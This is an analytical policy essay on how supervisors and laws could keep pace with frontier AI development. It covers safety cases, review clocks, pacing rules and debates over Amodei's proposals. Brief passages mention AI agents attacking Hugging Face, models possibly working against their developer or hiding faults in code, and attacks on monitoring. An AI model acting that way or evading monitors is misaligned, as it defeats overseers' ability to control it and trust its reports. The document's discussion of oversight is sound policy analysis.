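OpenAI accepts safety cases in principle but writes them itself. Embedded evaluators may test parts of the argument, but OpenAI decides whether it is good enough to proceed, whereas under supervision somebody else would decide.

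Safety cases for the hardest problems remain sketches. Elasky and colleagues mention one in which debate training would support the claim that a model is honest. It assumes that debate gives the model a trustworthy reward and that long, persuasive arguments don't hide flaws from the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions another, based on the argument that monitoring and restrictions would make it acceptable to deploy a powerful model even if the model might work against its developer. According to the paper, nobody has yet demonstrated a case of this kind.

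### A persuasive case may be wrong

Critics can object that a safety case rewards good advocacy. The developer chooses the evidence, hires skilled writers and knows what the examiner wants to hear. If the developer's model exceeds its staff's expertise, they may use it to help write the case, and could then present an argument they can't check themselves.

A safety case failed in an older industry, military aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although engineers had prepared a safety case for the fleet only a few years earlier. An official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

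The debate experiments support the objection. A safety case without an opponent is like advice from a single adviser. In Khan's experiment, single advisers misled AI judges more as they became more persuasive, and in Carro's, they didn't help people at all. But the same experiments suggest a remedy. The supervisor could give an independent team the developer's evidence and pay it to argue that the system is unsafe. Elasky's results suggest that one good critique may be enough if the team understands the system better than the examiner does and the examiner checks the critique's main points herself.

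An opposing team would work best when the company's staff know more than the examiner, because other people can match the staff's knowledge. If the model outperforms everyone in a field, the team would need help from other models, preferably from different developers so that they are less likely to share its errors. The team could also ask the developer to replace long arguments with evidence that is easier to check, such as a formal proof that an agent can't change its own permissions.

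If the model knew more than the opponents in every relevant field, they might find no fault in the case either because it had none or because they couldn't recognize one, and the examiner couldn't tell which. She could still refuse approval because the developer had not proved its claim, but only if the law let her do so without first proving that the system was dangerous.

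## Supervisors that use AI themselves

Banks and AI companies use AI to read documents, write code and make decisions faster, and their supervisors could do the same. If AI halved both the time a technology's capability takes to double and the supervisory lag, the technology would change no more during the lag than it did before.

AI might also make up for a shortage of staff. In the World Bank paper *AI for Risk-Based Supervision*, Dohotaru, Prisacaru and colleagues (2025) argue that most countries can't realistically expand their supervisory agencies, so the agencies must get more from the people they have. Examiners spend much of their time collecting, checking and comparing data before they can apply any judgement. Dohotaru and colleagues expect AI to take over most of this routine work, while people keep making the critical decisions.

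### Hsu's roadmap

Michael Hsu, the former head of the OCC, wrote in a July 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre that small improvements in supervision won't be enough. Banks are growing larger and more complex while supervisors lose staff, so he wants supervision to improve tenfold and proposes three changes.

Hsu wants agencies to revise their priorities continuously. Most now set them once a year and largely carry over the previous year's. He also wants agencies to look first for what has changed and to mix specialists with generalists who learn quickly. These changes would partly address Tarullo's complaint that examiners stick to an official list of risks, if agencies stop punishing people for raising a concern that turns out to be wrong.

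Hsu would also vary the intensity of supervision. Software would check routine items such as required documents. Staff would continuously follow a bank's own risk reports and internal audits. They would save full examinations for the most serious matters, including banks that look unusual and comparisons across banks.

Hsu's last proposal is for supervision teams that share the same standards and can act on their own. Before the 2008 crisis, the team at each bank made its own judgements, and many teams believed their bank was better than average. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank then added committees and standard procedures, which made supervision more consistent but slower. The proposal doesn't require AI, but it might have helped more than any software at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors spent more than seven months on an enforcement agreement they never delivered.

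Hsu offers no evidence that a tenfold improvement is possible, and arithmetic suggests it would be hard to get from faster tools alone. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast. Speeding up half the work 24-fold makes the whole job less than twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work, but examiners still have to interview managers, argue over findings and wait for the bank to reply. Hsu's plan to replace some full examinations with lighter monitoring could save more time, because it removes work.

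### Linking supervisors' AI to banks' AI

Jón Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann expect AI-driven crises to unfold within minutes or hours, so they go further than Hsu. In their Systemic Risk Centre essay of September 2025, they argue that the staff who supervise banks, rather than the IT department, should lead their agencies' work on AI. They also want a direct link between the authority's AI and each bank's AI. The authority could then find out how a bank's system would respond to, say, a sudden fall in bond prices or a new rule.

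Danielsson and Uthemann call building this connection technically straightforward, and it may be, but getting a reliable answer is harder. A bank's system might act differently in a real crisis, and its best response would depend on what other banks did. The authority would have to put the same scenario to many banks, work out the combined effect of their answers, and ask again. The Bank of England ran a somewhat similar exercise in 2024, in which firms could change their strategies as conditions developed.

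Another proposal is for central banks to set up automatic facilities that supply cash while banks' AI systems are still deciding whether to join a bank run, because a committee might meet too late. But an automatic facility needs a trigger, and the banks' systems could learn what it is. If the central bank lent whenever bond prices fell by 5% in ten minutes, banks might hold less cash of their own, or even sell bonds to set off the lending. A central bank could limit the damage by automating only small, well-secured loans.

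### Does federated learning keep data secret?

Supervisors in different countries often can't legally share confidential data about banks. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that they train a joint model through federated learning, which works as follows:

1. A central computer sends every authority the same starting model.
2. Each authority trains its copy on its own data.
3. It sends back the model's new weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and keeps the data.
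4. The central computer averages the weights and sends out the combined model for another round.

South Korea's financial regulator already uses the technique. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report in an S&P Global article that about 130 financial institutions there jointly train a model to detect telephone scams.

Danielsson and Uthemann write that there is "practically no way" to work back from a model's weights to individual records. They cite no evidence, and the claim is too strong. A simple model might multiply each input by a weight, then add up the results and a constant. If an authority trains it for one step on a single bank record, the weight on an input changes by c × x and the constant by c, where x is the record's value for that input and c depends on the model's error. Anyone who sees both changes can divide the first by the second to get x. If the weight changed by 0.0014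 and the constant by 0.02, the bank's confidential figure was 0.07.

Training on many records at once blends them, so this method reveals only an average. But in 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han at MIT reconstructed images and text from the updates that neural networks produced when training on small batches. Danielsson and Uthemann also rely on the model having far more weights than it needs, but such a model can memorise individual records, which can make the problem worse. A very large bank would be especially exposed because its figures are unlike any other bank's.

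Engineers can reduce the risk by encrypting the updates so that the central computer can read only their sum, or by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Federated learning exposes much less than pooling the data would, but an authority should still test whether outsiders can recover records from the updates before training a model on confidential bank data.

### The Mills Review

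The most detailed official plan comes from Britain, where the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked Sheldon Mills to lead a review of how AI could change retail financial services. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model", in which AI agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence in them, draft requests for information and keep track of unresolved issues. In time, they might exchange information directly with firms' own agents.

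Mills would limit how much these agents could do alone. He describes five roles for a person working with AI: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the consultant level, the AI recommends and a person decides. At the approver level, the AI prepares an action for a person to authorise. At the observer level, the person only watches while the AI acts within agreed limits, and Mills advises the FCA not to go that far. A central bank that followed the same advice couldn't have the automatic crisis lending that Danielsson and Uthemann want.

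His best argument for the model is that a supervisor can see patterns across firms that no firm can see in its own data. Suppose 20 lenders use the same AI model, and each normally makes about 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications. An update raises this to 23. Each lender's count varies by about 4 by chance, so none of them would notice. Across all 20 lenders, the total rises from 400 to 460, while chance variation is only about 20. A supervisor who collected the figures promptly would have good reason to investigate.

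Firms would have to supply timely data in a standard form, which would be harder for small firms. The FCA would need a secure way to identify each agent, limit its permissions and record what it did. It would also have to decide how large a deviation deserves attention, since Mills warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking. All this is still a recommendation, and the FCA's board and executives will decide whether to adopt it.

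### How far supervisors have got

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, has the broadest recent figures. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 130 central banks and regulators and 352 financial firms, including 203 financial technology companies.

| | Firms | Regulators |
|---|---|---|
| At an advanced stage of adopting AI | 40% | 20% |
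| At least piloting generative AI | 71% | 52% |
| At least piloting AI agents | 52% | 28% |
| Use no foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) | 5% | 24% |
| Use no cloud computing provider | 14% | 46% |

Respondents placed themselves on a five-stage scale: very limited, exploring, piloting, scaling and transforming. "Advanced" means the top two stages. In rich countries, 33% of regulators were at an advanced stage, compared with 10% elsewhere. Participation was voluntary, so organisations interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Only two of the regulators operate in North America, so the survey is a poor guide to the American agencies.

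The overall figures also overstate how common AI is in supervision. Only 5% of regulators had fully deployed it in supervision and inspection, and another 19% were piloting it. Only 5% collected data on whether AI makes markets move together, which they would need to check Danielsson and Uthemann's warning.

Fernández and colleagues report an even wider gap for generative AI. In a 2025 survey of 148 supervisors, 2% had it in sustained use, compared with 30% of financial firms that claimed to have deployed it fully. More than half of the supervisors said they lacked the ability to assess AI tools and models. The article also cites a catalogue of 390 supervisory tools, 304 of which use AI. About 61% of those are in operation, and the rest are prototypes or early trials. The company that owns the catalogue helped write the article.

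Some of the tools seem to save a lot of time. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, worked with the University of Trento on software that looks for misleading environmental claims in bond documents. The software reportedly cut the analysis from four hours to ten minutes. An unnamed central bank uses an AI agent that picks out high-risk areas at a supervised firm and suggests what staff should do next. The bank told interviewers that reviews now take less than a day instead of a week.

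Nobody appears to have checked these figures independently, and they don't measure how many real problems the tools miss. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of regulators said the value of their AI was hard to measure. The nearest example at an AI company is less encouraging. METR and Redwood found that AI was often unreliable for reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Faster reading shortens only part of the lag, because supervisors still have to decide and act.

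Dohotaru and colleagues found that many supervisors still collected data from firms by email, and that their standard forms often lacked the detail needed to find the cause of a problem. They wrote that AI would bring very little benefit without more detailed data.

### Most alarms may be false

Even an accurate tool can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a supervisor has 10,000 files, 1% of which contain a serious problem, and a tool flags 95% of the files with problems and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 95 files with problems and 495 sound ones, so about 84% of its alarms would be false.

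| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files with a problem | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound files | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, the share of correct flags is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of files with problems, d is the share of those that the tool flags, and f is the share of sound files that it flags by mistake.

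The tool is still useful, since examiners can find 95 of the 100 problems by reading 590 files instead of 10,000. It would be a bad basis for penalties, because five out of six flagged files are sound. An agency improving the tool should focus on reducing false alarms. Catching every problem would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while cutting mistaken flags from 5% of sound files to 1% would raise it to 49%.

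### Buying tools from the companies under supervision

OpenAI's models were the most widely used among both regulators (48%) and firms (76%) in the survey, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. This creates no direct conflict for bank regulators, who don't supervise OpenAI. But a supervisor of AI developers might be buying its main tool from a company it oversees. That company might see examiners' questions, change the model during an investigation, or threaten to withdraw the service.

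Danielsson and Uthemann also worry about leaks, especially to foreign suppliers, but they estimate that a first-rate private system would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They suggest commissioning systems from domestic suppliers. This wouldn't solve the problem for an American supervisor of AI developers, because many of the best suppliers would be the companies it supervised.

A supervisor could run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, on its own computers, so that the developer couldn't see the supervisor's questions or alter the model. Such a model might be less capable than the best commercial ones, but it would be good enough for much routine work. For harder tasks, the supervisor could use one company's model to examine another company and check the important findings by hand, because the model's developer would benefit from findings that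 damaged a competitor.

If a firm and its supervisor use the same AI supplier, that also increases the risk that they will make the same mistakes. If each AI misses 10% of problems, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same problems.

A supervisor could measure how similar the two systems' mistakes are by planting 1,000 known problems in test files and running both systems on them. Survey figures on suppliers can't show this. If the mistakes were independent, systems with these error rates would miss about 10 of the same problems. If they missed 60 in common, the supervisor would know that it needed a different model or a different kind of check.

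### Examiners who trust the tool

Examiners may approve what an AI tool suggests without thinking for themselves. Reed and colleagues warn that staff at regulated firms may do this, and examiners have similar reasons to. An examiner who follows the tool can blame the software for a mistake, but she must explain herself if she overrules it and is wrong. Examiners may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss flags without much thought after reading dozens of flagged files that turn out to be sound.

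Requiring a person's approval, as Mills does, is therefore not enough. Agencies can have examiners record their own view of some files before seeing the tool's. Agencies can also plant files with known answers and measure how often examiners correct the tool.

Supervisors would learn more from planted files than from spot checks of files the tool has passed. In the example above, only 5 of the 9,410 unflagged files contain a problem, so a random sample of 300 would probably contain none, even if the tool had missed three times as many.

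Supervisors must also be able to defend their decisions in court. A bank that loses its licence will want to know why, and a high risk score from a model won't be an adequate answer. The most accurate models often combine many variables in ways that hide which ones mattered, and a language model's explanation of its own output may be false. Fernández and colleagues list legal defensibility among the concerns that limit which models supervisors can use.

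The best solution is probably to let the tool find evidence and have the examiner base her decision on the evidence itself. If the tool finds three emails showing that managers ignored a warning, the examiner can read them and cite them in her order. A court doesn't need to know how the software found them. The agency should still record what the tool flagged and what it cleared, in case a firm claims that the tool unfairly singles out companies like it. This approach is somewhat slower, and it doesn't work when the only evidence is a statistical pattern. Such a pattern can justify an investigation but probably not a penalty.

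### The developer gets the best model first

Supervisors of AI developers have an extra disadvantage, because a developer can use a new model internally for months before anyone else can. If the length of tasks that AI can handle doubles every four months, and the supervisor gets each model four months after the developer does, the developer's AI can always handle tasks twice as long as the supervisor's AI can.

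Mills argues that regulators need many of the same AI capabilities as the attackers they are trying to stop. A law could apply the same principle to AI developers by giving the supervisor access to each model as soon as the developer starts using it for its own work. But the supervisor knows least about the newest model. If examiners suspect that it hides faults in its code, they can't rely on it to check that code.

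Supervisors could use an older, better-understood model for the main checks and use the new one for advice that they must verify. Experiments on scalable oversight suggest that weaker judges can benefit from a stronger model's help, but that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. An older model should remain adequate for simpler jobs, such as comparing what the company's AI agents did with what they had permission to do. It would be least adequate for judging whether the new model's research was sound, the task with which supervisors would most need help.

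## Tying the pace of development to the pace of review

If supervisors can't judge new models as fast as developers build them, a rule could make developers wait for review. Embedded evaluators, better tests and AI tools are meant to shorten the supervisory lag, whereas such a rule would lengthen the technology's doubling time. With a lag of five months and a doubling time of four, the AI time horizon grows 2.4-fold before supervisors respond effectively. If waiting stretched the doubling time to eight months, the horizon would grow only 1.5-fold over the same lag.

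### When a review starts, and what has to wait

A supervisor can schedule reviews by capability instead of by date, starting one when a system reaches a stated level or changes by a stated amount. For example, it could review a developer each time the time horizon of its best model doubles. The number of reviews per year would then vary with the pace of development, but the amount of change between reviews would stay the same, whereas with annual reviews that amount depends on how fast the models improve.

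A trigger based on capability works only if someone keeps measuring capability, and the measure can fail for the most capable models, where it matters most. METR's time horizon is unreliable above 16 hours, so a supervisor who relied on it might never learn that the best models' time horizon had doubled again. Simpler triggers, such as the start of a large training run, are easier to observe but are weaker evidence of danger.

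Neither kind of review requires a company to stop and wait for the results. A company could hand over a model on the day it crosses a threshold and finish its successor before the reviewers report. A completion rule adds that requirement by forbidding a specified next step until the review is finished. Its effect depends largely on which step it forbids.

In this example, a developer trains a model in three months, and a single outside team takes four months to review each one. Every new model is an equal advance, and the time horizon doubles every four months if nothing has to wait for review.

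| Rule | Models trained per year | Models released per year | Yearly growth in the best model's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing waits | 4 | 4 | 8-fold |
| Release waits for the model's own review | 4 | 3 | 8-fold |
| Training waits for the previous model's review | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.4-fold |

A rule about training slows both release and the work inside the company, while a rule about release protects customers but lets staff keep using each new model to build the next. The last row probably exaggerates the effect, since researchers would keep improving their methods while they waited, making the next model a bigger advance.

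### Two clocks and review debt

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two numbers for each generation of models. The first, time to build, runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second, time to check, is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review defined in advance. The review should cover what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. They avoid the phrase "time to understand" because, unlike a review, understanding may have no end.

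The next table follows the same developer and review team, with nothing waiting and the first model ready at the start of the year.

| Model | Ready | Review starts | Review ends | Time from ready to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Second | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| Third | Month 6 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Fourth | Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 16 | 7 months |

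After a year, the company has built four models, the team has reviewed three, and a fifth model is just arriving. If building takes b months and checking takes c, the backlog after t months is about

t × (1/b − 1/c)

which is one model after 12 months and three after 36. By then each result arrives more than a year after its model was ready.

A second team would clear the backlog, since two teams could review six models a year. But each review would still end a month after the next model was ready. Hiring more reviewers shortens a review only if they can divide up the work on it.

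A developer builds up what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt when it trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one. Review debt is therefore different from a backlog. With two teams, the company in the example has no backlog but may have a lot of review debt. A company with a long backlog may have little review debt if the backlog consists of minor variants of one well-understood model.

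The ratio between the training and review times, three to four in this case, is a warning sign and not a safety threshold. A review can be adequate even if it takes longer than training, and nothing changes abruptly when the two times are equal. A company that rented more chips might train the same model in half the time, which would worsen the ratio without making the model more dangerous. A careless review would improve the ratio by taking less time, without making the model safer.

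So the important requirement is a completion rule that the developer publishes in advance. The rule might call for named evaluations, a review of every serious incident, and a decision to resolve or explicitly accept each listed uncertainty. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to medical trials, in which researchers write down beforehand what will count as success. They also expect companies to game the clocks and the criteria. A supervisor should therefore keep both clocks and the raw logs, record the building clock in stages so that companies can't quietly start it late, and publish any override.

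Two weaknesses remain. A company that can "accept" an uncertainty by itself can accept all of them and carry on, so it matters who has the power to accept them. The rule also covers only recognised problems, so a rule about serious incidents would probably not have stopped anything at OpenAI between the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 and the July audit.

A developer could publish its clocks and its rule now, without permission. Making the rule binding is harder, because a company that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore leave that step to the contract they propose for supervision.

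### Tightening requirements when the industry speeds up

A completion rule applies to one company at a time. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a tool that responds to the pace of the whole industry. The idea comes from Basel III, the international bank rules that let authorities make banks hold extra capital when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. The equivalent for AI would be extra safeguards on the models that developers use internally: more testing and independent audits, stricter network isolation, fewer tools for agents, and limits on how quickly a company deploys new models.

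A Capability Surge Index would help the authority decide when to tighten these requirements. It has three inputs:

- how fast the leading developers' combined "effective compute-at-risk" has been rising;
- whether models have crossed danger thresholds that the authority declared in advance;
- how steeply scores are rising on standard tests of AI agents.

Effective compute-at-risk is meant to estimate how much harm a misbehaving model could do. For a model m it is

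C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

where C is the effective computation used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, and 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far. A model with 100 units of training computation, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer cuts its reach to 0.1, it scores 8.

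These relative scales could mislead an authority that wants to measure change. Suppose three companies each have a model with 100 units of computation, full reach and autonomy of 1, for a total of 300. One company then doubles its model's autonomy. That model sets the new standard of 1, the other two drop to 0.5, and the total falls to 200. From the index, the authority could conclude that the industry had slowed when it had just made a large advance. It might notice the mistake from the test scores, but a fixed scale for autonomy would avoid it.

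Mehta favours "guided discretion", under which the authority must respond to the index in public but decides for itself whether to change any requirement. He concedes that the index can't distinguish general progress from a competitive race. Discretion lets officials ignore a false alarm, but it also lets them hesitate, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did. Having to explain themselves publicly would put some pressure on them.

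Averages over past months also react late. Two months after a sudden speed-up, a six-month average would reflect only a third of it. Mehta wants to measure over periods of weeks to a few quarters, and would tighten controls at once if a model crossed a declared danger threshold. Requirements would loosen again when development slowed, which he thinks would help the system survive changes of government.

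Nobody could calculate the index today, because no authority collects the figures from every developer in a standard format. The Office of Financial Research took almost a decade to do that for the repo market. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and says his measures need to be calibrated and tested.

### Amodei's three essays

In the six months to November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive moved from asking for checks on release to asking for limits on development.

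In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments should regulate frontier models like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable. Amodei warned that this power would need safeguards against political favouritism.

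By September Amodei wanted the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and he cited an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, without halting training. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two would be very useful. He wanted embedded evaluators to be followed by common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and then by agreements with countries such as China.

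On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation based on five principles. The details below come from press accounts.

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before training it or using it internally, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- **Testing and auditing.** Regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release.
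- **Embedded evaluators.** Frontier developers would have to host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.
- **Pacing.** Governments would block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

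The second and fifth principles cover internal work, which a rule about release does not. The fifth is a completion rule that takes effect when the technology reaches a specified capability.

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily. It postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The Straits Times reports that it recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. It says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

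Anthropic's waiting period for self-improvement is 14 days, a small fraction of what Amodei recommends. That is ten working days, and the evaluators' voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs 20. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic would have fitted into 90 days but not 60. Anthropic's period and Amodei's also both end on a set date, even if nobody has finished checking. Someone would also have to decide what counts as improving a later model, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and may fix a bug in the training software on any given day.

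In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its own policy.

### When the reviewer is late

A rule that makes release wait for a completed review should say what happens if the review misses its deadline. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, within a period set by Congress. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or equipment, the developer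 could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) calls the deadline the blueprint's crux. The requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects a shortage of expert staff, not computing power.

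Her estimate of roughly five frontier developers allows a rough calculation. If each finishes four models a year and a review takes four months, CAISI needs

5 × 4 × 4/12 = 6.7

teams, so seven. Suppose it has four and the legal deadline is also four months. It can complete at most 12 of the 20 reviews. Under OpenAI's rule, companies could release the other eight without a finished review. If models had to wait instead, the backlog would grow by eight a year.

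The default also changes each side's incentives. If a missed deadline means permission, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, so the law should stop the clock while CAISI waits for information. If it means a ban, the developer will answer quickly and perhaps lobby for a bigger CAISI budget, but officials will have less reason to hurry. Khan suggests a limited extension as a compromise. American drug regulation uses another, in which companies pay fees that fund reviewers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commits to target review times, but a missed target doesn't approve the drug.

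OpenAI's choice reflects a reasonable concern that a single official could keep a model off the market by doing nothing. For most products, liability and disclosure after release may be an adequate substitute for prior approval, but Khan points out that neither can undo a catastrophe.

She also warns that if the federal law overrode state laws on the same risks before CAISI had working tests, developers would face neither the state laws nor the tests. OpenAI wants the federal law to override those state laws. Amodei disagrees, and says in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that he wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

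### Timing under existing rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to combining all three approaches. Signatories report to the European AI Office on a model's risks by the time they put it on the market. They update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if something undermines their argument that the risks are acceptable. They reassess their safety framework at least yearly. During development, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a given amount of training computation. They promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, so each developer decides whether its own review is complete.

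California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially changed frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Large developers must review their safety frameworks once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their summaries on internal use are due quarterly or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

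New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

None of these rules requires a developer to wait for an outside review to finish. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but neither step is automatic. Mehta adds that models a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside the EU's regime. Those could be a frontier developer's most important models.

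### The case against waiting

Amodei offers some of the best support for the argument that slowing down would lead to more deaths. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a future model led to treatments that saved a million people a year, a six-week delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths. He also complains that new drugs take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and opponents can fairly ask why an FDA for AI would be any quicker.

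Earlier alarms have also been wrong. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear that it would be used to produce fake news and spam. GPT-2 did no great harm and now looks primitive.

Supporters of a delay respond to the concern about delayed benefits by noting that people could keep using existing models in the meantime, including for medical research. New treatments must still go through trials, so a six-week delay in development may not delay treatments by six weeks. If the delay lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by more than about 0.12 percentage points, it saves more lives on average than the 115,000 lost because of it. Supporters think a reduction of that size is easily achievable. Opponents doubt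 that six weeks would change the odds at all, and neither side has measured the effect.

GPT-2 is a weak precedent for models related to ones that have already broken into real companies' systems. But the GPT-2 case does show that developers can misjudge a danger, which is a reason to have outsiders set the thresholds and to relax them when the evidence changes.

The objection that most worries American politicians is that slowing down would let China catch up. According to WPXI, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept going. The lead would survive one such delay, but a rule that added two months to each of four models a year could use up most or all of it. Amodei proposes combining pacing with tighter export controls on chips, and using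 the time to make American models harder to steal, which matters because a stolen model would shrink the lead more than a short delay would.

President Trump has rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In September he said the country is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese state media described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much weaker step than limiting the pace of development. Without the president's support, any American completion rule will have to come from companies, states or a Congress willing to override him.

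Critics on both left and right suspect that the rules would protect the companies proposing them. The Blaze argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks every one of his proposals happens to benefit Anthropic, and that he would revise any that hindered the company. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day he announced the six-week delay, which suggests investors didn't see it as a sacrifice, though a single day's price can have many causes.

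Exempting everyone below the frontier answers part of this objection, and Mehta would scale requirements to each developer's size and capability. A pacing rule can even help smaller companies, because the leader has to stop first at a new threshold while others catch up. But a start-up that reaches the frontier would face the full cost of review with much less revenue than its larger rivals. Karpf's own remedy is government enforcement, because he thinks voluntary monitoring doesn't work.

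Developers can also game a trigger. They might rush to cross a threshold before stricter rules arrive, conceal progress, or rewrite the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level. It had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it originally promised. In 2026 it replaced its commitments to pause with published roadmaps and risk reports, as Mehta notes.

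This history is a good argument against letting a company control its own trigger, but a weaker one against triggers set in law, which a company can't rewrite by itself. Mehta suggests using standard scoring tables, publishing both the company's own score and the standard one, and penalizing false reports. Banks found ways around their risk rules despite similar measures, so Mehta's would probably reduce gaming but not end it.

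Some people object that pacing is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pacing would not help if no amount of review could make such a system safe. Amodei believes careful developers can build one safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for this belief.

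### Disputes that evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts that researchers could measure, such as how far Chinese developers narrow the gap during an American delay, what a review costs a small company compared with a large one, and how often a review finds something that changes a decision. If ten consecutive four-month reviews changed no decisions, the case for waiting would be weaker, provided the reviewers had been able to find problems planted to test them.

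A company could also measure how a waiting period affects self-improvement by letting one research group use a new model immediately, making a similar group wait 60 days, and comparing their progress. A small difference would mean that the wait barely slowed progress, and so had little downside but also little benefit.

Anthropic's own delay is a less controlled test. In January, METR could repeat its earlier attacks on Anthropic's monitoring to see whether they still work. If they failed, that would be better evidence that the company used the time well than the 18,000 repairs, which measure effort.

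Other disagreements would remain no matter how much data there was. People who agreed on every probability could still differ over how many cures they would delay to make a disaster slightly less likely, and over whether a company, a president or a legislature should make that choice. The probability of the worst outcomes is a factual question too, but nobody can estimate it from past cases, so officials will have to choose a default before they know it.
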